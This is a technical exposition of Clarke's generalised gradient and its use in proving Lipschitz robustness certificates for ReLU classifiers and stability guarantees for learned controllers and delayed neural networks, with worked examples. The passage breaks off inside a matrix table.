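# Generalised gradients for ReLU networks in stability and robustness certificates

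## How a derivative bound becomes a guarantee, and why ReLU breaks the argument

A generalised gradient is a set of slopes that replaces the derivative at a point where a function has a corner. Researchers use it to prove limits on how far a neural network's output can move when its input moves. They may want to show that a small change to a photograph cannot change the label a classifier gives it, or that a gust of wind cannot set off a growing oscillation in a system run by a learned controller. Such a proof is called a certificate. It is usually found by computation and holds for every input in a stated region or every trajectory of a system. Many certificates start from a bound on the network's derivative, but networks built from the ReLU function have no derivative at some inputs, so the generalised gradient is used there instead.

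### Networks, slopes and sizes

Each layer of a feedforward neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to each entry of the result. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation σ(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. It has no derivative at x = 0, and a point like this is called a kink.

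A neuron is one of these numbers together with its activation. Two neurons are enough for an example that will serve throughout:

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂)

The first neuron switches on across the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and the second across the line x₁ = x₂. These two lines cut the plane into four wedges. On each wedge f is linear, so its gradient (the list of its partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂) is constant.

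| First neuron | Second neuron | Wedge | f equals | Gradient | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ < −\|x₂\| | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x₂ > \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | √2 | 2 |
| off | on | x₂ < −\|x₁\| | −x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) | √2 | 2 |
| on | on | x₁ > \|x₂\| | 2x₂ | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

A network with several outputs has one gradient per output. Stacked as rows, these gradients form a matrix, the Jacobian.

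The last two columns of the table measure the gradient in two ways because there is more than one way to measure the size of an input change. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a vector. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the max norm is the largest absolute coordinate, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute coordinates. If input changes are measured in a norm ‖v‖, gradients should be measured in its dual norm ‖g‖\*, the largest value of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. Then |g·v| ≤ ‖g‖\*‖v‖ for every g and v. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the max norm and the 1-norm are dual to each other. An attacker who may shift every pixel a little is limited in the max norm, so the last column gives the relevant gradient size.

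The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for all pairs of inputs. It is global if the pairs range over all inputs and local if they range over one region.

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can be computed quickly without derivatives. ReLU satisfies |σ(a) − σ(b)| ≤ |a − b|, so its constant is 1, and the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. In the Euclidean norm, the example's first layer stretches every vector by exactly √2 and its output weights (1, −1) contribute another √2, so the product is 2, the same as the longest gradient in the table. In the max norm, each layer contributes a factor of 2 and the product is 4, although no gradient in the table measures more than 2. The product combines the worst case of each layer, but no single input produces both. The bound is sound, meaning that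 the true value never exceeds it, but here it is twice too large, and a tighter bound requires looking at the slopes.

### From a margin to a radius

A classifier computes one score per class and reports the class with the highest. Write F_c for the winning score at an input x and m for the margin, the gap between F_c and the runner-up. Suppose every difference F_c − F_j, for each rival class j, has Lipschitz constant at most L. Adding a perturbation δ to the input can then lower each difference by at most L‖δ‖, so each stays at or above m − L‖δ‖. That number is positive whenever

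‖δ‖ < m / L

and within this radius the label cannot change. Some authors use the constant of the whole score vector instead, and then the formula needs a correction, since one score can fall while another rises. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give it for the p-norm, the norm that adds up p-th powers of the coordinates and takes the p-th root: divide m by 2^(1−1/p) L. The extra factor is √2 for Euclidean length and 2 for the max norm.

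A yes-or-no classifier has a single score, and the certified radius is the absolute value of that score divided by L. Suppose the example network answers "yes" when f is positive. At the input (0, 1) the score is 1, so the global Euclidean constant 2 certifies a radius of 0.5. The answer actually changes at the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, about 0.71 away. A local constant certifies this full distance, because the open disc of radius 1/√2 around (0, 1) lies inside the wedge with gradient (1, 1), where the constant is √2. No certificate could cover a larger disc. A local constant is only guaranteed to hold inside its region, so the certified radius can never exceed the radius over which the slopes have been bounded.

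*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified radius. A large margin also doesn't help without a small Lipschitz constant, because a standard network can have a wide gap between its scores that closes within a very short distance of the input.

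### Where certification stands

The formula is attractive because it takes little computation. If L is known in advance, one run of the network gives both the label and the radius. Brau and colleagues compare this with three alternatives. Adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked examples, tends to make it harder to fool but gives no guarantee. Formal verification uses a solver to check the network, but complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice the computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. It works with any model but needs a lot of computation, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

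Most current Lipschitz work builds the constant into the network by forcing every layer to have Lipschitz constant 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) acknowledge in *LipNeXt* that this approach had struggled to scale, and train networks of up to two billion parameters to address this. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their largest model classifies 57.0% of test images correctly and certifies 41.2% as both correct and stable within a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A second model, trained for radius 1, classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4% at that radius.

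These are real gains over earlier Lipschitz models (about 8 percentage points at radius 1), but the radii are small. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change 1,296 of a photograph's many thousands of colour values by one step each. In *LiST* (2026), certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because a certificate may be too cautious, and accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound, because an attack may miss the worst case.

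These guarantees mostly do not yet extend to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

If a network was trained without constraints on its Lipschitz constant, the constant has to be worked out afterwards, and computing it exactly is NP-hard. According to Luo and colleagues, the layer-by-layer product is quick to compute but typically loose, estimates from sampled gradients are often tight but provide no guarantee, and exact integer-programming methods work only on small networks. Generalised gradients matter most in this setting, where a better bound has to come from the slopes of the trained network.

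### From slopes to stability

A feedback controller reads the state of a system, acts on it, reads the new state and acts again, so an error can feed on itself. Take a system with one number as its state:

x_{t+1} = 0.5 x_t + π(x_t) + e_t

Here π is the controller, with π(0) = 0, and e_t is a disturbance. Without control or disturbances, the state halves at every step. Let s_t be the average slope of π between 0 and x_t, so that π(x_t) = s_t x_t and the system becomes x_{t+1} = (0.5 + s_t) x_t + e_t. If every slope of π lies between −1 and 0.3, and the average slope does too, the factor in brackets lies between −0.5 and 0.8. Each step therefore keeps at most 80% of the old state. Starting from rest, the total size of the state over time (the square root of its summed squares) is at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times that of the disturbances.

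The guarantee depends on the sign of the controller's slope as well as its size. A Lipschitz constant of 1 limits only the size, so it also allows a slope of +1, which would multiply the state by 1.5 at each step and make it grow without bound.

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to continuous-time systems with multiple inputs and outputs. They consider all controllers whose partial derivatives stay within chosen limits, with a lower and an upper limit for each pair of controller input and output. They measure stability by the L₂ gain, the worst-case ratio of output energy to input energy over time. If a certain convex optimisation problem has a solution for the chosen limits, the gain is finite for every controller that meets them. The gain also stays finite while learning changes the controller, provided that the controller always stays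 within the limits. This suits reinforcement learning, where the controller improves by trial and error on the system it controls.

The definition of the collection requires the limits to hold for the partial derivatives at every observation the controller might receive. A ReLU controller has no such derivatives at its kinks, so on a literal reading the theorem does not apply to it.

### The step that needs a derivative

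The toy system above relied on an assumption that deserves a proof: if all slopes of π lie between two limits, so does its average slope. For differentiable functions this is the mean value theorem. If g is continuous from a to b and has a derivative everywhere in between, then some point c between them satisfies

g(b) − g(a) = g′(c)(b − a)

In words, the function has its average slope somewhere along the way. With several inputs, one walks the straight line from x to y and applies the theorem to the value of f along it. The result is a point z on the line with f(y) − f(x) = ∇f(z)·(y − x), where ∇f is the gradient, and the dual norm then gives

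|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ ‖∇f(z)‖\* ‖y − x‖

A bound on the dual norm of the gradient is therefore a bound on the Lipschitz constant. The line segment between the two inputs must stay inside the region where the gradient bound holds, so Luo and colleagues require a convex region when they equate the Lipschitz constant with the largest gradient norm. If a network has several outputs, the argument must be applied to each one separately, because the intermediate point z on the segment may differ between outputs.

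The absolute value function is a small ReLU network, |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x). Between −1 and 2 it rises by 1 over a distance of 3, so its average slope is 1/3. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so no point has slope 1/3 and the mean value theorem fails.

The Lipschitz inequality still holds, since a change of 1 over a distance of 3 is well within a constant of 1. We can repair its proof by splitting the interval at zero and treating each half separately, but for a network with thousands of neurons that means tracking every kink a line might cross. The stability argument also needs the average slope itself, not just the inequality. In one dimension that slope, 1/3, lies between −1 and 1, but for a Jacobian with many entries we first have to define "between".

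### Do kinks matter if they have measure zero?

A certificate must account for the kinks because it covers every input, including those an adversary picks. This is true even though the kinks in the example network fill only two lines in a plane, where an input drawn at random from any smooth distribution lands with probability zero.

The line between two inputs can also run along a kink. The example network rises from 2 to 4 between (1, 1) and (2, 2), and every point on that segment has x₁ = x₂, where the second neuron switches. At (1, 1), the slope of f in the x₁ direction is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ does not exist. The same is true all along the segment. The mean value theorem uses the gradient at some point on the segment, but f has no gradient at any of these points.

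Kinks matter even more when the network is a controller. Both kinks in the example pass through the origin, as all kinks do in a ReLU network without added constants. If the controller is meant to bring the system to rest at the origin, the system operates mostly near the kinks and settles on them.

The reply is partly right. Shifting the segment from (1, 1) to (2, 2) very slightly sideways moves it into a wedge where the gradient exists, and barely changes the function's values at its ends. Gradients at the differentiable points do determine a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant, but this is a fact about piecewise-linear functions and needs its own proof. In general, a bound on the derivative at almost every point does not limit how much a continuous function can change. The Cantor function, a standard counterexample, increases continuously from 0 to 1 with derivative 0 almost everywhere.

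Software computes a network's gradient by multiplying slopes layer by layer, and when a neuron's input is exactly zero, it has to use some number for a slope that does not exist. A sound method needs a rule for that case, preferably one that keeps every slope a nearby input could produce, along with all their weighted averages. For |x| at zero, this would be the whole interval from −1 to 1, which contains the missing 1/3. Frank Clarke's 1975 definition assigns this same set.

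## 1975 to 2004: Clarke's generalised gradient, its rules, and an early use on neural networks

In *Generalized gradients and applications*, Clarke (1975) developed a theory of slopes for functions with corners. For a smooth function, his generalised gradient is the ordinary gradient. For a convex function, it is the subdifferential, the set of slopes of all planes that touch the graph at a given point and lie nowhere above it. He also applied the theory to a problem close to stability, characterising flow-invariant sets, which are regions that no solution of a differential equation leaves once inside.

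The theory covers locally Lipschitz functions, which have a finite Lipschitz constant on some ball around each point. Every ReLU network is locally Lipschitz because the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is finite.

### Two definitions of one set

Take a locally Lipschitz function f, a point x and a direction v. The generalised directional derivative is

f°(x; v) = lim sup (f(y + tv) − f(y)) / t, as y → x and t ↓ 0

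Here f°(x; v) is the steepest rate at which f rises in direction v as the step length shrinks to zero and the starting point approaches x. The generalised gradient ∂f(x) is the set of all vectors g with g·v ≤ f°(x; v) for every v. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Clarke generalized derivative* uses this definition.

The function −σ at zero shows why the starting point y has to move. If y stays at zero, −σ changes at rate −1 for a step to the right and 0 for a step to the left. A slope g would then need g ≤ −1 and −g ≤ 0, which is impossible. If y can move, a short step to the right from just left of zero gives rate 0, and a short step to the left from just right of zero gives rate 1. The conditions become g ≤ 0 and −g ≤ 1, so the set of slopes is [−1, 0].

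The other definition uses ordinary gradients:

∂f(x) = co { lim ∇f(xᵢ) : xᵢ → x, f differentiable at each xᵢ }

Here co stands for the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages. The definition needs points near x where the function is differentiable. By Rademacher's theorem, a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero. Such a set contains no ball, so every ball around x contains points where the function is differentiable. Near x, the norms of the gradients at these points are at most the local Lipschitz constant, so some sequence of gradients converges as the points approach x, and the generalised gradient is not empty.

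To see that the definitions agree, let M be the largest limit of ∇f(y)·v over differentiable points y approaching x. Each ∇f(y)·v is a limit of the quotients in the first definition, so M ≤ f°(x; v). For the reverse inequality, let ε > 0. At every differentiable point close enough to x, the slope in direction v is at most M + ε. Almost every short segment in that direction meets the non-differentiable points in a set of zero length, and a Lipschitz function of one variable is the integral of its derivative. So f rises by at most (M + ε)t over such a segment, and by continuity over every other short segment too. Hence f°(x; v) ≤ M + ε. The largest inner product with v is therefore the same for both sets, whatever the direction v, and two compact convex sets with that property are equal.

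The integral step fails for the Cantor function, which is not Lipschitz. The argument still works if we discard any further set of measure zero before taking limits. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same set another way, through the L-derivative. Abbas Edalat developed the L-derivative in domain theory, a mathematical theory of computing with approximations.

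For ReLU, the gradient is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the hull of the limits at zero is [0, 1]. Under the directional definition, σ°(0; 1) = 1 and σ°(0; −1) = 0, so a slope g must satisfy g ≤ 1 and −g ≤ 0, which gives the same interval.

### The example network at the origin

All four wedges of the example network f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) touch the origin, so all four gradients are limits there. Their convex hull is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 1), or equivalently

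∂f(0, 0) = { g : |g₁| + |g₂ − 1| ≤ 1 }

The generalised directional derivative is the largest value of g·v over the corners, f°(0; v) = v₂ + max(|v₁|, |v₂|). In the direction (1, 0) it equals 1, although f is zero all along the x₁ axis, because f rises at rate 1 in that direction just above the origin, in the wedge with gradient (1, 1).

At the point (1, 1), only the second neuron switches, and the set is the line segment between the gradients (1, 1) and (0, 2). Inside a wedge, the set contains only that wedge's gradient.

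### Size, and the mean value theorem

The generalised gradient is nonempty, convex and compact (closed and bounded). If f has Lipschitz constant L near x, then ‖g‖\* ≤ L for every g in ∂f(x), because the gradients near x satisfy this bound and limits and averages preserve it. Also, if xᵢ → x and slopes gᵢ in ∂f(xᵢ) converge to g, then g belongs to ∂f(x).

Where f is continuously differentiable, the generalised gradient of f at x is {∇f(x)}. A derivative at x alone does not guarantee this. For example, the function x² sin(1/x), with value 0 at zero, has derivative 0 there, but its slopes nearby oscillate between roughly −1 and 1, so its generalised gradient at zero is [−1, 1]. This cannot happen with ReLU networks, because a piecewise-linear function that has a derivative at a point is linear around it.

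Lebourg's mean value theorem restores the step that ReLU broke. If f is Lipschitz on an open set containing the segment from x to y, then some point z strictly between them and some g in ∂f(z) satisfy

f(y) − f(x) = g·(y − x)

The proof restricts f to the segment. Let θ(t) = f(x + t(y − x)), and let φ be θ minus the straight line joining its values at t = 0 and t = 1. Then φ is zero at both ends, so it has a minimum or maximum at some t in between. At a minimum, φ does not decrease in either direction, so φ°(t; ±1) ≥ 0 and the slope 0 belongs to ∂φ(t). At a maximum, the same reasoning applies to −φ. In both cases, the average slope θ(1) − θ(0) belongs to ∂θ(t).

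The last step relates the slopes of θ at t to those of f at z = x + t(y − x). We have θ°(t; s) ≤ f°(z; s(y − x)) because the left side uses only starting points on the line, while the right side uses all starting points near z. Every slope in ∂θ(t) therefore equals g·(y − x) for some g in ∂f(z), which completes the proof.

The generalised gradient resolves both failures from the previous section. For |x|, the set at zero contains the missing slope 1/3. For the example network between the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), every g in the set along the kink gives g·(1, 1) = 2, which equals the rise in the network's output.

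For a function F with several outputs, the generalised Jacobian ∂F(x) is the convex hull of limits of nearby Jacobians. The mean value theorem then needs one more convex hull, over all points of the segment:

F(y) − F(x) ∈ co ∂F([x, y]) (y − x)

Suppose the left side lay outside the set on the right. That set is compact and convex, so some vector w would satisfy w·(F(y) − F(x)) > w·k for every k in it. Since w·F has a single output, Lebourg's theorem gives a slope of w·F at some z on the segment. That slope has the form wᵀJ with J in ∂F(z), because we may discard the points where F has no Jacobian. Therefore w·(F(y) − F(x)) = w·J(y − x), which contradicts the inequality for k = J(y − x).

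Yu, Cao and Wang (2007), in *An LMI approach to global asymptotic stability*, state the vector theorem without the extra hull, using one matrix from one point of the segment. That version is false, as F(t) = (|t|, |t − 1|) shows between t = −1 and t = 2. Its slope is (−1, −1), then (1, −1), then (1, 1), each over a distance of 1, so the average slope is (1/3, −1/3). At t = 0 the second entry can only be −1, and at t = 1 the first entry can only be 1, so the average is not available at any single point. The error does not affect their results, because they apply the theorem only to a function whose i-th output depends on the i-th input alone, and Lebourg's theorem can then be applied to each output separately.

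The vector theorem also makes precise the sense in which an average Jacobian lies "between" others. For a given pair of inputs, it can be replaced by a weighted average of generalised Jacobians along the segment joining them. If those Jacobians all satisfy a bound on individual entries or on a matrix norm, so does their weighted average. A bound on the norm of the generalised Jacobians over a convex region is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the network there, and Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that the smallest such bound equals the Lipschitz constant.

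### Sums and compositions

A certificate program doesn't usually list the wedges of a network. It works from the slopes of single neurons and combines them, which requires rules for sums and compositions. For sums the rule is

∂(f₁ + f₂)(x) ⊆ ∂f₁(x) + ∂f₂(x)

where the right side contains every sum of a slope from each set. The symbol is an inclusion because the right side may be too large.

| Function | Point | Set from the sum rule | Generalised gradient |
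|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) + σ(−x) = \|x\| | 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| σ(x) − σ(x) = 0 | 0 | [−1, 1] | {0} |
| 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) = x | 0 | [0, 2] | {1} |
| σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) | (0, 0) | the square above | the same square |
| σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) | hexagon with corners ±(1, 1), ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) | square with corners ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) |

The third row is an example from Jordan and Dimakis for which PyTorch returns the slope 2. In the last row, the corner (1, 1) of the hexagon would require the first two neurons to be on and the third to be off. No input produces this combination, since the sum of two positive numbers is positive. The sum rule still allows it because it lets each neuron's slope vary independently. In the max norm, the resulting Lipschitz bound is 2, while the true constant is 1.

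The inclusion is at least safe for certificates, because a set that is too large may give a loose bound but never a false one. Christian Clason's lecture notes, *Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2017), contrast this with convex analysis, where the general inclusion runs the other way and the combined set may miss slopes.

Equality holds when both functions are regular at x. A function f is regular at x if its ordinary one-sided derivative exists in every direction v and equals f°(x; v). Convex functions are regular, and so is the maximum of finitely many continuously differentiable functions. Jorge Cortés's tutorial *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) gives the generalised gradient of such a maximum as the convex hull of the gradients of the functions that attain it. The rule stays exact when regular functions are added with non-negative weights. However, most networks also have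 negative output weights, and −σ is not regular at zero.

Regularity is sufficient but not necessary for the sum rule to be exact, as the example network shows. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an exact test for a sum of ReLUs of linear functions minus another such sum, at points where all the neurons switch. The sum rule is exact there if and only if the span (the set of all linear combinations) of the weight vectors of the neurons with a plus sign shares only the zero vector with the span for the neurons with a minus sign. In the example network, the spans are two lines through the origin, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), so they meet only at zero and the rule is exact. In the last row of the table, the weight vectors of the plus neurons span the whole plane, so the condition fails and the rule is not exact.

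Compositions obey a similar rule. For an outer function f and inner functions z₁, …, zₙ, *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2022) has it in the form

∂(f ∘ z)(x) ⊆ co { Σ αᵢhᵢ : α ∈ ∂f(z(x)), hᵢ ∈ ∂zᵢ(x) }

This is the chain rule with every choice of slopes allowed. For a network with one hidden layer, input weights W₁ and output weights W₂, it produces the matrices W₂DW₁, where D is diagonal. The entry of D for a neuron is 1 if the neuron's input is positive, 0 if it is negative, and any value in [0, 1] if it is zero.

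When the inner function is continuously differentiable, the chain rule becomes an equality if any of three conditions holds: the outer function is regular, its negative is regular, or the inner function's derivative is surjective, meaning that its outputs fill the whole space. Clason and Tuomo Valkonen give these conditions in *Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2020). A single neuron σ(w·x + b) meets the first condition, and its generalised gradient at a kink is exactly [0, 1]w. The example network meets the third, because its two-by-two matrix of input weights is invertible.

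Deeper networks have kinks in the inner function too. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule is still exact for networks in general position, which means that, with d inputs, the places where any k neurons switch together form finitely many flat pieces of dimension d − k. Almost every choice of weights and biases satisfies this condition. A controller without biases violates it if the first layer has more neurons than inputs, because all of those neurons switch at the origin. The chain rule may then be loose at the origin, which is the controller's operating point.

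### Partial derivatives and projections

Jin and Lavaei's stability theorem bounds each partial derivative of a controller separately. Clarke's construction gives two replacements for a partial derivative, and they can differ.

The generalised partial derivatives with respect to x₁ are the slopes in the generalised gradient of f as a function of x₁ alone, with the other inputs held fixed. Alternatively, one can compute the full set ∂f(x) and project it onto the first coordinate.

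At the origin of the example, f(x₁, 0) = σ(x₁) − σ(x₁) = 0, so the partial set for x₁ is {0}. Since f(0, x₂) = σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂) = x₂, the partial set for x₂ is {1}. The square's projections are larger, [−1, 1] and [0, 2], because the partial sets miss slopes that occur arbitrarily close to the origin. For example, the slope in x₁ is 1 at (0, 0.001).

This difference does not affect bounds that hold throughout an open region. Let f be locally Lipschitz on an open region U, and let a ≤ b. Then the generalised partial derivatives of f with respect to xᵢ lie in [a, b] at every point of U if and only if the i-th coordinates of all its generalised gradients do.

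Suppose first that the coordinates lie in [a, b]. The comparison between θ and f in the proof of Lebourg's theorem also works along a coordinate axis, so every generalised partial derivative is the i-th coordinate of some g in ∂f(x) and therefore lies in [a, b].

Suppose that the generalised partial derivatives lie in [a, b]. Wherever f is differentiable, its ordinary partial derivative is one of the generalised ones, so it also lies in [a, b]. Conversely, suppose that the ordinary partial derivatives lie in [a, b] wherever f is differentiable, and take any x in U and any g in ∂f(x). By definition, g is a weighted average of limits of gradients at points approaching x, and those points eventually lie in U because U is open. The i-th coordinates of these gradients therefore lie in [a, b]. A closed interval contains all limits and weighted averages of its points, so the i-th coordinate of g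 also lies in [a, b].

The second half used only the differentiable points, so for a locally Lipschitz function it is enough to bound the ordinary partial derivatives at almost every input. This justifies the previous section's claim that differentiable points determine a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant.

Bounding each coordinate separately still loses information about which slopes occur together. Around the origin of the example, these bounds give the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 2], which contains (1, 2). The absolute values of that vector's coordinates add up to 3, but the sum is at most 2 for every vector in the square.

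### Where the tool stops

All of this depends on the function being locally Lipschitz. A ReLU network is locally Lipschitz, but its gradient is not. In the example, the gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 2) across the line x₁ = x₂. Clarke's construction therefore applies to the network but not to its gradient, so it can't be used in arguments that need a bound on curvature.

Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, shows the corresponding failure in training, where the variables are the weights. He uses one neuron σ(wx + b) and the squared error on one data point, with input 1 and target 1. Starting from a point on the line w + b = 0, subtracting ε from both w and b turns the neuron off, and the gradient of the error is (0, 0). Adding ε to both instead turns the neuron on, and the gradient is (2ε − 1)(1, 1). Between these two settings, the change in gradient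 divided by the change in weights is (1 − 2ε)/(2ε) for small ε. This ratio is 49 at ε = 0.01 and 499 at ε = 0.001, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

Smoothing ReLU's kink doesn't help, because Katende shows that the Lipschitz constants of the smoothed networks' gradient maps grow without limit as the smoothed activation approaches ReLU. He instead proposes bounding the generalised Jacobian of the training step over a region away from the kinks. The ordinary Jacobian usually exists in such a region, so the proposal adds little for ReLU. His result concerns the weights during training and doesn't affect certificates for how a trained network responds to its inputs.

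### Delayed neural networks

Qi and Qi (2004), in *Deriving sufficient conditions for global asymptotic stability of delayed neural networks*, applied these tools to networks that evolve in continuous time. Each neuron's state changes in response to the other neurons, and some of their signals arrive late. Up to a positive factor and a sign convention, the version that Yu and colleagues study is

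x′(t) = −b(x(t)) + Aφ(x(t)) + Bφ(x(t − τ)) + u

Here u is a constant input, τ is the delay, and A and B are the weights of the immediate and delayed signals. The functions b and φ act on each neuron separately. The slopes of bᵢ are at least lᵢ > 0, and those of the activation φᵢ lie between 0 and kᵢ. Neither bᵢ nor φᵢ has to be differentiable everywhere.

The goal is global asymptotic stability, meaning that the network settles at the same equilibrium from every starting state and that small disturbances stay small. Many earlier conditions assumed that an equilibrium exists, or that the activations have bounded outputs. Qi and Qi showed that several of these assumptions were unnecessary. Without the boundedness assumption, the theory can also cover ReLU, which has unbounded output and satisfies the slope condition with kᵢ = 1.

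At an equilibrium the state is constant, so the delay drops out and only the sum W = A + B matters:

b(x) = Wφ(x) + u

Suppose x and y are both equilibria. Subtracting their equations and applying Lebourg's theorem to each bᵢ and φᵢ gives (M − WN)(y − x) = 0, where M is diagonal with entries mᵢ ≥ lᵢ and N is diagonal with entries nᵢ in [0, kᵢ]. If every matrix M − WN of this kind is invertible, then x = y, so there is at most one equilibrium.

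Yu and colleagues report three conditions from Qi and Qi, each sufficient for uniqueness. K and Λ are the diagonal matrices of the kᵢ and lᵢ.

- The matrix |W|KΛ⁻¹ has no eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The entries of WNM⁻¹ are no larger in size than those of |W|KΛ⁻¹, so 1 is not an eigenvalue of WNM⁻¹ and M − WN = (I − WNM⁻¹)M is invertible.
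- Every principal minor of −W is at least zero. (A principal minor is the determinant left after deleting some rows and the matching columns.) Expanding the determinant of M − WN gives the product of the mᵢ, which is positive, plus terms that are at least zero.
- The largest eigenvalue μ of (W + Wᵀ)/2 is less than l/k, where l is the smallest lᵢ and k the largest kᵢ. If (M − WN)v = 0, put r = Nv. Then r·Mv = r·Wr ≤ μ‖r‖², while the limits on the slopes give r·Mv ≥ (l/k)‖r‖². So r = 0, hence Mv = 0 and v = 0.

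Yu and colleagues instead try to derive all three from the requirement that 2ΛK⁻¹ − W − Wᵀ have only positive eigenvalues. That derivation has a gap because the first condition does not guarantee this requirement. For example, if Λ and K are identity matrices and the only nonzero entry of a two-by-two W is an off-diagonal 4, the first condition holds, but 2ΛK⁻¹ − W − Wᵀ has the eigenvalue −2.

A unique equilibrium need not be stable. For example, the single ReLU neuron x′(t) = −x(t) − 2σ(x(t − τ)) + 3, with W = −2, has its only equilibrium at x = 1. A small deviation y from it follows y′(t) = −y(t) − 2y(t − τ). Once the delay τ exceeds 2π/(3√3), about 1.2 time units, small deviations grow because the correction arrives so late that it pushes the state away from equilibrium.

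Stability therefore needs a condition that treats A and B separately. In one version from Yu and colleagues, it is enough to find a symmetric matrix H with positive eigenvalues such that

2ΛK⁻¹ − A − Aᵀ − BH⁻¹Bᵀ − H

also has only positive eigenvalues. Their proof constructs an energy-like function that decreases along every solution, and uses the slope limits from Lebourg's theorem to bound its rate of change. For one neuron with Λ = K = 1, the condition reduces to A + |B| < 1, which the unstable example violates. For many neurons, the search for H is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose constraints require matrices to have no negative eigenvalue.

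## 2018: a quadratic constraint from bounds on partial derivatives, extended to ReLU

In the delayed networks that Qi and Qi studied, each activation acts on a single neuron, so one slope describes how its output responds to its input. A learned controller usually has several inputs, and each output may depend on all of them. Jin and Lavaei therefore bound the partial derivative of each output with respect to each input. Their Lemma 3.2 turns these bounds into quadratic inequalities, which a stability proof can use in place of the controller. They prove the lemma for differentiable functions and extend it to ReLU in two sentences, without a proof. The extension holds, but only for locally Lipschitz functions on regions of a suitable shape.

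### One inequality for each slope

Let f have n inputs and m outputs. Suppose that throughout a region B the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j lies in an interval [a_ij, b_ij]. For two inputs x and y in B, split the change in output i into one term per input:

f_i(x) − f_i(y) = q_i1 + … + q_in, where q_ij = δ_ij(x_j − y_j)

The number δ_ij is an average slope. It depends on x and y but always lies in [a_ij, b_ij].

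Now let c_ij be the centre of the interval and c̄_ij its half-width. Since δ_ij is within c̄_ij of the centre, (δ_ij − c_ij)² ≤ c̄_ij². Multiplying by (x_j − y_j)² and rearranging gives

(c̄_ij² − c_ij²)(x_j − y_j)² + 2c_ij q_ij(x_j − y_j) − q_ij² ≥ 0

The left side factors into (q_ij − a_ij(x_j − y_j))(b_ij(x_j − y_j) − q_ij), so the inequality places q_ij between a_ij(x_j − y_j) and b_ij(x_j − y_j). The quadratic form holds whether x_j − y_j is positive or negative, and it combines easily with the energy functions used in stability proofs, which are usually quadratic too.

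Jin and Lavaei multiply each inequality by a number λ_ij ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and add the results. The sum is at least zero for every choice of multipliers. A semidefinite program can then search for multipliers for which the stability proof holds.

Their own example has two inputs, two outputs and an unknown constant a with |a| ≤ 0.1:

f(x₁, x₂) = (tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, sin x₂)

The slope of tanh(0.5x₁) lies between 0 and 0.5. Over all allowed values of a, the slope of the first output in x₁ therefore lies in [−0.1, 0.6], which has centre 0.25 and half-width 0.35. The slope of the second output in x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and the other two slopes are zero. The lemma gives

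- 0.06(x₁ − y₁)² + 0.5q₁₁(x₁ − y₁) − q₁₁² ≥ 0
- (x₂ − y₂)² − q₂₂² ≥ 0
- −q₁₂² ≥ 0 and −q₂₁² ≥ 0, so both of these terms are zero.

A Lipschitz bound is much less informative here. The smallest Lipschitz constant valid for every a is 1. If x₁ increases by 1 and x₂ stays fixed, this constant allows the pair of outputs to change by any vector of length up to 1. The inequalities above allow the first output to change by between −0.1 and 0.6, and the second not at all.

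The older Zames–Falb constraint applies to few learned controllers. Control theorists often use it for functions of one variable, but as Jin and Lavaei describe it, it requires slopes that are never negative. Its version for several inputs and outputs applies only to gradients of convex functions.

### The sign in the matrix form

Jin and Lavaei also write the weighted sum as vᵀMv, where the vector v contains the input differences followed by all the q_ij. For a single slope with multiplier 1, the matrix M should be

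| | x − y | q |
|---|---|---|
| **x − y** | c̄² − c² | c |
| **q** | c | −1 |

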